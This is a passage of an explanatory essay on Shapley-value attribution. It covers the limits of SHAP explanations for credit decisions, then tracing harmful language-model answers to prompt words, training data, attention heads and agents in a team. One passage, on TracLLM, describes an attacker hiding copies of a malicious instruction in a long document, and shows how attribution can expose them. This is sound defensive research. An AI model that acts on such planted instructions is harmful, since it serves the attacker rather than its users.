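Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Greater confidence without greater accuracy is a good reason to worry about this, though it isn't direct evidence that the explanations made people follow the model when it was wrong. Participants made many more mistakes on cases where the model's error was large, but those cases may have been hard for everyone.

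The audit also tested whether standard benchmarks predict how useful people find an explanation. One benchmark, sparsity, measures how far the scores concentrate on a few features. Another, insertion, restores features in order of importance and tracks how quickly the model's certainty recovers. None of the benchmarks was positively associated with clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. The filtered conditional variant scored best on both sparsity and insertion, yet participants found it unusually confusing.

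This is a strong reason not to choose an explanation for reviewers by benchmark alone. But confidence is a poor measure of usefulness when accuracy doesn't rise with it, and clarity is a flawed measure too. Participants found joint-marginal scores the clearest, although drawing each missing feature separately makes impossible records even more likely.

The results may not carry over to experienced loan officers, because most participants for each dataset reported no specialist knowledge of the subject, and only five were professional analysts. The study also couldn't measure how people adapt over months of use. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, which sells fraud-detection software, and this if anything makes the lack of a measured benefit more credible.

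### The case for using the scores anyway

A lender has to choose which reasons to give, and the alternatives to SHAP can be worse. A loan officer who picks reasons by hand may favour the ones that are easiest to defend. SHAP applies the same rule to every applicant, and an auditor with the model, the background data and the settings can repeat the calculation, exactly or within a known sampling error.

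Efficiency can also help check whether an explanation matches the rating used in the decision. In the Austrian case, the company's explanation pointed to a different rating from the one behind the refusal. Shapley scores calculated for a different rating would generally have the wrong total, although a correct total doesn't prove that the individual scores are right.

The scores can also show people where to look. Kumar and colleagues accept that the scores might help guide an investigation into a data error, a spurious correlation or an inappropriate bias, though they doubt that the scores can answer such questions directly. An applicant who sees "payment history" on a notice can check the credit file for a missed payment recorded by mistake. A reviewer who sees a large score for an unfamiliar feature can look up the original record. In both cases the score only has to draw attention to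 something the person can verify by other means, which is much easier than justifying the refusal.

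## Crediting the parts of a language model

When a language model gives a harmful answer, developers want to know which part of the system to change. They can apply Shapley's rule to the words of the prompt, the training examples, the model's internal components or the agents in a team. In each case, $v(S)$ can be the probability of the harmful answer when only the players in $S$ are present.

| Players | What "absent" can mean | Decision that could rest on the score |
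|---|---|---|
| Words or passages in the prompt | Hidden behind a placeholder | Which text to filter or rewrite |
| Training examples | Left out of training, or of one training step | Which data to remove before retraining |
| Neurons or attention heads | Output set to zero, or taken from another prompt | Which component to switch off |
| Agents | Removed, or replaced with a better agent | Which agent to correct |

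Shapley scores can identify possible causes of a harmful answer that testing one part at a time would miss, especially when several parts can each cause the same answer. But parts with equal scores may need different fixes. The more direct test is to change the suspected cause and see whether the harmful answer persists. This takes little compute for a prompt but often a great deal for training data.

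### Words in the prompt

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) hides words by replacing them with a marker for unknown text. For a model that writes answers, it measures how likely the model is to produce its original answer from the remaining text. This is a problem for safety work. If hiding a word leads the model to give the same dangerous advice in different wording, the original answer becomes less likely and the word gets credit, even though hiding it made the advice no safer.

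Hiding words also produces text unlike anything people write, and it can reverse the meaning of what is left. Kang and colleagues give the example "Her acting never fails to impress". Suppose a model rates the sentiment as 1 with both "never" and "fails" visible, $-1$ with only one of them, and 0 with neither. Each word lowers the rating by 1 if it is revealed first and raises it by 2 if it is revealed second, so each gets the average, $+\tfrac12$. Someone reading these scores would conclude that "fails" is a mildly positive word.

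To find out how much such interactions matter, Kang and colleagues tested how well different explanations predict a model's output when random words or sentences are missing. Their measure, $R^2$, is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average output. SPEX scores combinations of words, while SHAP and LIME score words separately. They used DistilBERT, a small text classifier, for the reviews and Llama-3.2-3B for the questions.

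| Task | Length of text | SHAP | LIME | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | 8–15 words | 0.62 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | $-17.31$ | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Questions about several articles | 8–15 sentences | $-1.09$ | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| Questions about several articles | 64–127 sentences | $-0.31$ | 0.53 | 0.63 |

The figure of $-17.31$ is less bad for SHAP than it looks, because Shapley scores have to add up to the full output but don't have to predict the output well when half of a text is hidden. Suppose the output is 0 when every word is hidden and 1 when none are, and averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.1 when a random half is hidden. Even exact Shapley scores would predict 0.5 on average for these half-hidden texts, which makes $R^2$ at most $-8$. The comparison with LIME is therefore more informative about interactions. SPEX's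 advantage over LIME is large for the short question texts and modest for the long ones.

SPEX can handle about 1,000 words because a small number of word combinations usually accounts for most of the variation in the output. It uses an error-correcting code to choose which words to hide, so it can identify the important combinations without listing every possible one. It still needed about 16,000 to 43,000 model runs per text in these tests.

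In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of runs about tenfold. They noticed that when a combination of words matters, the smaller combinations inside it usually matter too. Boosted trees are good at learning this pattern, so ProxySPEX trains them to imitate the language model on partly hidden texts, then extracts the interactions from the trees. Across four datasets, its predictions were about 15% to 25% more faithful than those of an additive model. Removing the words and passages it selected also changed the output over 20% more than removing those the additive model selected. The largest language model in these tests had 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026.

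A case study in *SPEX* gave GPT-4o mini, a commercial model, a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. Asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was answering the familiar version of the puzzle. This hypothesis is more useful than SHAP's scores, and a developer could test it in a few runs by replacing the trolley with a shopping cart and keeping the rest of the story the same.

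Long prompts may also contain several passages that would each produce the harmful answer. *TracLLM* (2025) uses Shapley values to search long contexts for the responsible text. It considers two extreme cases, an existence game, where any one responsible passage is enough, and a unanimity game, where all of them are needed. It proves that in both games, any group of text containing a responsible passage gets a positive score. If an attacker hides ten copies of a malicious instruction in a document, deleting one copy doesn't change the answer, but each copy scores 1/10. The scores therefore reveal all ten copies, unless someone discards small scores as noise.

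Other work is more optimistic about Shapley scores for text, but on narrower grounds. *Shapley in Context* (2026) calls them reliable for explaining language models' predictions in finance because they preserve axioms based on financial intuition. This is a reason to prefer them to a method that violates those axioms, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone edited the text. *TokenShapley* (2025) avoids sampling by computing exact scores for a nearest-neighbour model that stands in for the language model. These scores explain the language model only as far as the two models behave alike.

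### Training examples

In Data Shapley, which two research groups introduced in 2019, the players are training examples and $v(S)$ is the performance of a model trained only on $S$. To investigate a harmful answer, one could instead let $v(S)$ be the probability that this model gives that answer. Calculating the scores exactly would require training a model on every subset of the data, which is infeasible for a large language model.

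The scores can also be a poor guide to which data to keep. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*, consider someone who sees only the scores and has to say which of two datasets would train the better model. They adapt the approach of Bilodeau and colleagues and reach a similar result: without further assumptions about $v$, no rule is guaranteed to beat guessing. (They state this for any two datasets, but there is an exception. Efficiency settles the comparison between all the data and none.)

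Their example has three data sources. In the first case, each source covers a different third of what the model needs to learn. In the second, sources 1 and 2 both cover the same two-thirds and source 3 covers the rest. Every source scores 1/3 in both cases. Suppose the model is learning how to make a poison. Removing source 1 eliminates a third of this knowledge in the first case and none of it in the second, but a developer can't tell from the scores which case applies.

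Data Shapley does much better when some examples are plainly worse than others. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that if replacing a bad example with a clean one never makes the model worse, the clean examples get the highest scores. In their experiments with logistic regression, choosing data by score was about as good as choosing at random when all the labels were correct, but it matched or beat the best of 50,000 random selections when many labels were wrong. These results are encouraging for finding mislabelled data, but harmful documents may be harder to find, because a document that does harm only alongside another could improve the model in every other combination.

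Near-duplicates are a more common problem because web data contain so many. If several near-identical documents could each teach the model the harmful answer, they split the credit, as copies of a feature do. A filter that removes only high-scoring documents could therefore miss them all.

Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured this kind of dilution in real language models. They trained 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B on questions and answers, and each record had a 50% chance of being in each copy's training data. Some records were unique. Others belonged to groups of five whose answers differed by about one token, a word or part of a word. A record's influence on itself was the average reduction in the model's error on that record when its training data included it. (Averaging over random halves of the data in this way gives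 a Banzhaf value, not a Shapley value.)

| Records | Influence on itself | Similarity of generated answer to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | 1.410 | 0.070 |
| With near-duplicates | 0.495 | 0.363 |

Each near-duplicate had about a third of the influence of a unique record, yet the models reproduced its answer about five times as closely. If the records had contained private information, the near-duplicates would have been the greater risk despite their lower scores. Meeus and colleagues suggest comparing a record's largest influence with its second largest. The ratio averaged 9.1 for unique records and 1.3 for those with near-duplicates, so a low ratio is a good reason for a developer to look for near-duplicates.

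Standard methods for tracing a fact to its source also work less well when more documents repeat the fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught invented facts to Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, so that they knew which documents were responsible. When they increased the number of documents per fact from 1 to 50, the share of those documents that TRAK recovered fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and the share that EK-FAC recovered fell from 0.70 to 0.45. These methods use gradients, not Shapley values. Changing how they treat words that the model already predicts confidently, and counting only the highest-scoring words in each document, fixed much of the failure, raising recovery by 35 to 72 percentage points.

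### Scoring data during a single training run

Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid retraining by redefining the game. A model learns in many small steps, each using a batch of examples. Their method, In-Run Data Shapley, treats every step as a separate game, in which an absent example is one left out of that step's update. By additivity, an example's total score is the sum of its scores over all the steps.

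The score measures how much an example reduced the model's error on some chosen text $z'$, which could be the harmful answer. If $w_t$ is the model's parameters at step $t$, $\eta_t$ the step size and $\ell$ the error, an example $z$ scores approximately

$$\eta_t\,\nabla \ell(w_t, z') \cdot \nabla \ell(w_t, z).$$

This is positive when learning from $z$ moves the parameters in a direction that also makes $z'$ more likely. (The formula in the paper has the opposite sign, but its experiments treat positive scores as helpful.)

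The approximation treats each example's effect as independent of the others, so it doesn't dilute the credit of duplicates in the same batch. A more accurate version subtracts a term for interactions. If a document would score $a$ under the simple formula, and $b$ measures how quickly the benefit of repeating it runs out, each of $m$ copies in a batch scores

$$a - \tfrac{m}{2}\,b.$$

With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.1$, a single copy scores 0.95 and each of ten copies in the same batch scores 0.5. Copies in different batches belong to different games, so this term doesn't apply between them. A copy in a later batch gets less credit only if the model has already learned some of its content.

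The simple version adds almost no computation to training, and the more accurate one roughly doubles it. Wang, Mittal and colleagues used the method while training GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on a large public text collection. About 16% of the documents got negative scores. When they removed these documents and trained again, the new model reached the same error in about 25% fewer steps. This experiment tests the scores by intervention, but only for general performance. It doesn't show that removing the documents with the highest scores for one harmful answer would prevent that answer.

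The method also needs $z'$ before training starts, but developers usually discover a harmful answer afterwards. They could still approximate the method if they had saved copies of the model at different stages of training. The fast calculation also assumes that the model is trained with stochastic gradient descent, a simple algorithm. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) points out that the calculation doesn't carry over directly to Adam, another popular algorithm, and proposes an extension.

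More direct evidence on harmful behaviour comes from methods that don't use Shapley values. *Concept Influence* (2026) scored fine-tuning examples by their effect on a trait such as "evil" in Qwen2.5-7B. Retraining without the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced the trait in every setting, and training on only the top 10–20% could make the model more "evil" than training on the full mixture. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports nearly 100% precision in identifying harmful examples in mixed fine-tuning data. Both results concern fine-tuning, where the dataset is small enough to retrain on. Repeating a leading model's pretraining to check one answer would rarely be affordable.

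### Neurons and attention heads

Developers can also ask which part of the network produced the answer. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, treat individual neurons, or groups of them called filters, as players. Removing the 30 highest-scoring filters from Inception-v3, an image classifier, effectively destroyed its accuracy. They also used the scores to find filters responsible for biased predictions in face recognition, and suggested removing them as a quick fix.

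In language models, the players are often attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. When one part of a model is removed, others can compensate, which complicates any test by removal. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another layer's effect increased and partly made up for the loss. Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found "backup heads" that behave similarly. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this self-repair in Pythia-1B over a million tokens of text and found it in many heads in later layers. It also occurred in models of other sizes and families, but was usually incomplete.

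If either of two heads is enough to produce a harmful answer, testing them one at a time would clear them both, while Shapley scores of 1/2 correctly mark both as suspects. But the same scores also arise in two other situations:

| How the heads produce the answer | Score of each | Probability after removing one | Probability after removing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
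| Both are necessary | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Each adds half | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

If a developer switched off one head, the problem would remain unchanged in the first case, disappear in the second and be half solved in the third. The developer could tell these cases apart with three test runs, but not from the scores.

Partial compensation gives a less even split. If head A normally produces the harmful answer, and head B produces it with probability 0.6 only when A is off, then A scores 0.7 and B scores 0.3. Removing B from the intact model changes nothing, so B's score is wrong as an account of what happened. It is still useful as a warning that switching off A would leave the answer 60% likely.

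The best argument for using scores here is that there are too many combinations of parts to test them all. TinyLlama, a small language model, has 704 attention heads, which form about 247,000 pairs and 58 million groups of three, so developers need some way to choose which groups to remove and test. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) estimated Shapley scores for all 704 heads on school mathematics problems and found the highest in the middle layers. It used an approximation based on pairs, which could be unreliable where heads are redundant. If three heads could each produce an answer alone, and the approximation ignored interactions among all three, each would score 0 instead of 1/3.

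Butler and colleagues tested a related approach by using ProxySPEX to choose which heads to switch off in groups of three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, while keeping as much accuracy as possible on history questions. These pruned models did better on new questions than models pruned with an additive method or by taking the best of 5,000 random choices. Interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in deeper layers. The pruning result is good evidence that accounting for interactions helps in choosing which heads to remove, though the aim was to preserve a skill, and suppressing a harmful behaviour might be harder.

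Scores for components also depend on what "absent" means. Setting a head's output to zero may put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) instead gives an absent part the information it would have carried for a contrasting prompt. It divides each head into three players, which form only eight coalitions, so it can compute exact scores. For a harmful answer, the contrast might be a similar prompt that the model refused, and the scores would then explain why the model behaved differently on the two prompts.

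### Agents in a team

When several AI agents work together, one may make a mistake that another should have caught. Suppose a research agent reports a wrong dose and a checking agent approves it. If "absent" means replaced by a competent agent, the failure requires both agents to act as they did, so each gets half the blame. If it means removed from the team, the wrong dose gets through with or without the checker, so the research agent gets all the blame. A developer relying on the second set of scores would have no reason to improve the checker.

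Even with a clear definition, running every possible team takes a lot of computation. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a method that needs less, SLIC, and tests it on 50 cases from HealthBench, a set of medical questions. Compared with exact Shapley values, SLIC's error was 6.61, against 12.90 for a language model asked to judge the contributions as a whole. Its rankings were also close to the exact ones, with a rank correlation of 0.81. The test left out grading criteria on which the judge gave inconsistent grades, which probably made the task easier. More importantly, it measured how well SLIC reproduces Shapley values, not whether those values identify the agent a developer should fix.

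Benchmarks for locating failures test something closer to that second question. Who&When, for example, contains records of failed runs. *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) argues that language-model judges have low accuracy on such benchmarks because they confuse symptoms with causes. It uses Shapley values to divide responsibility and causal inference to find the step where the run went wrong. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) and *BLADE* (2026) both score predictions by whether they match one labelled agent and one decisive step. *BLADE* does this on the newer Who&When Pro.

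Shapley scores are a poor fit for benchmarks that allow only one culprit. In the example of the wrong dose, splitting the blame evenly between the two agents is reasonable, but such a benchmark would count the blame given to one of them as an error. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several valid explanations, and introduces MP-Bench, a benchmark annotated by multiple experts. It found that language models are much better at attributing failures than earlier benchmarks had suggested. Accuracy on a single-culprit benchmark is therefore only weak evidence for or against Shapley scores.

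Developers can test a suspected agent by correcting its message and replaying the rest of the run. They need several replays because agents' behavior can vary between runs. If a team would succeed in 40% of replays without any correction, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction helped, but five successes out of five would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. In the wrong-dose case, correcting the research agent's figure and making the checker reject the wrong figure are separate tests, and either change alone would prevent the failure.
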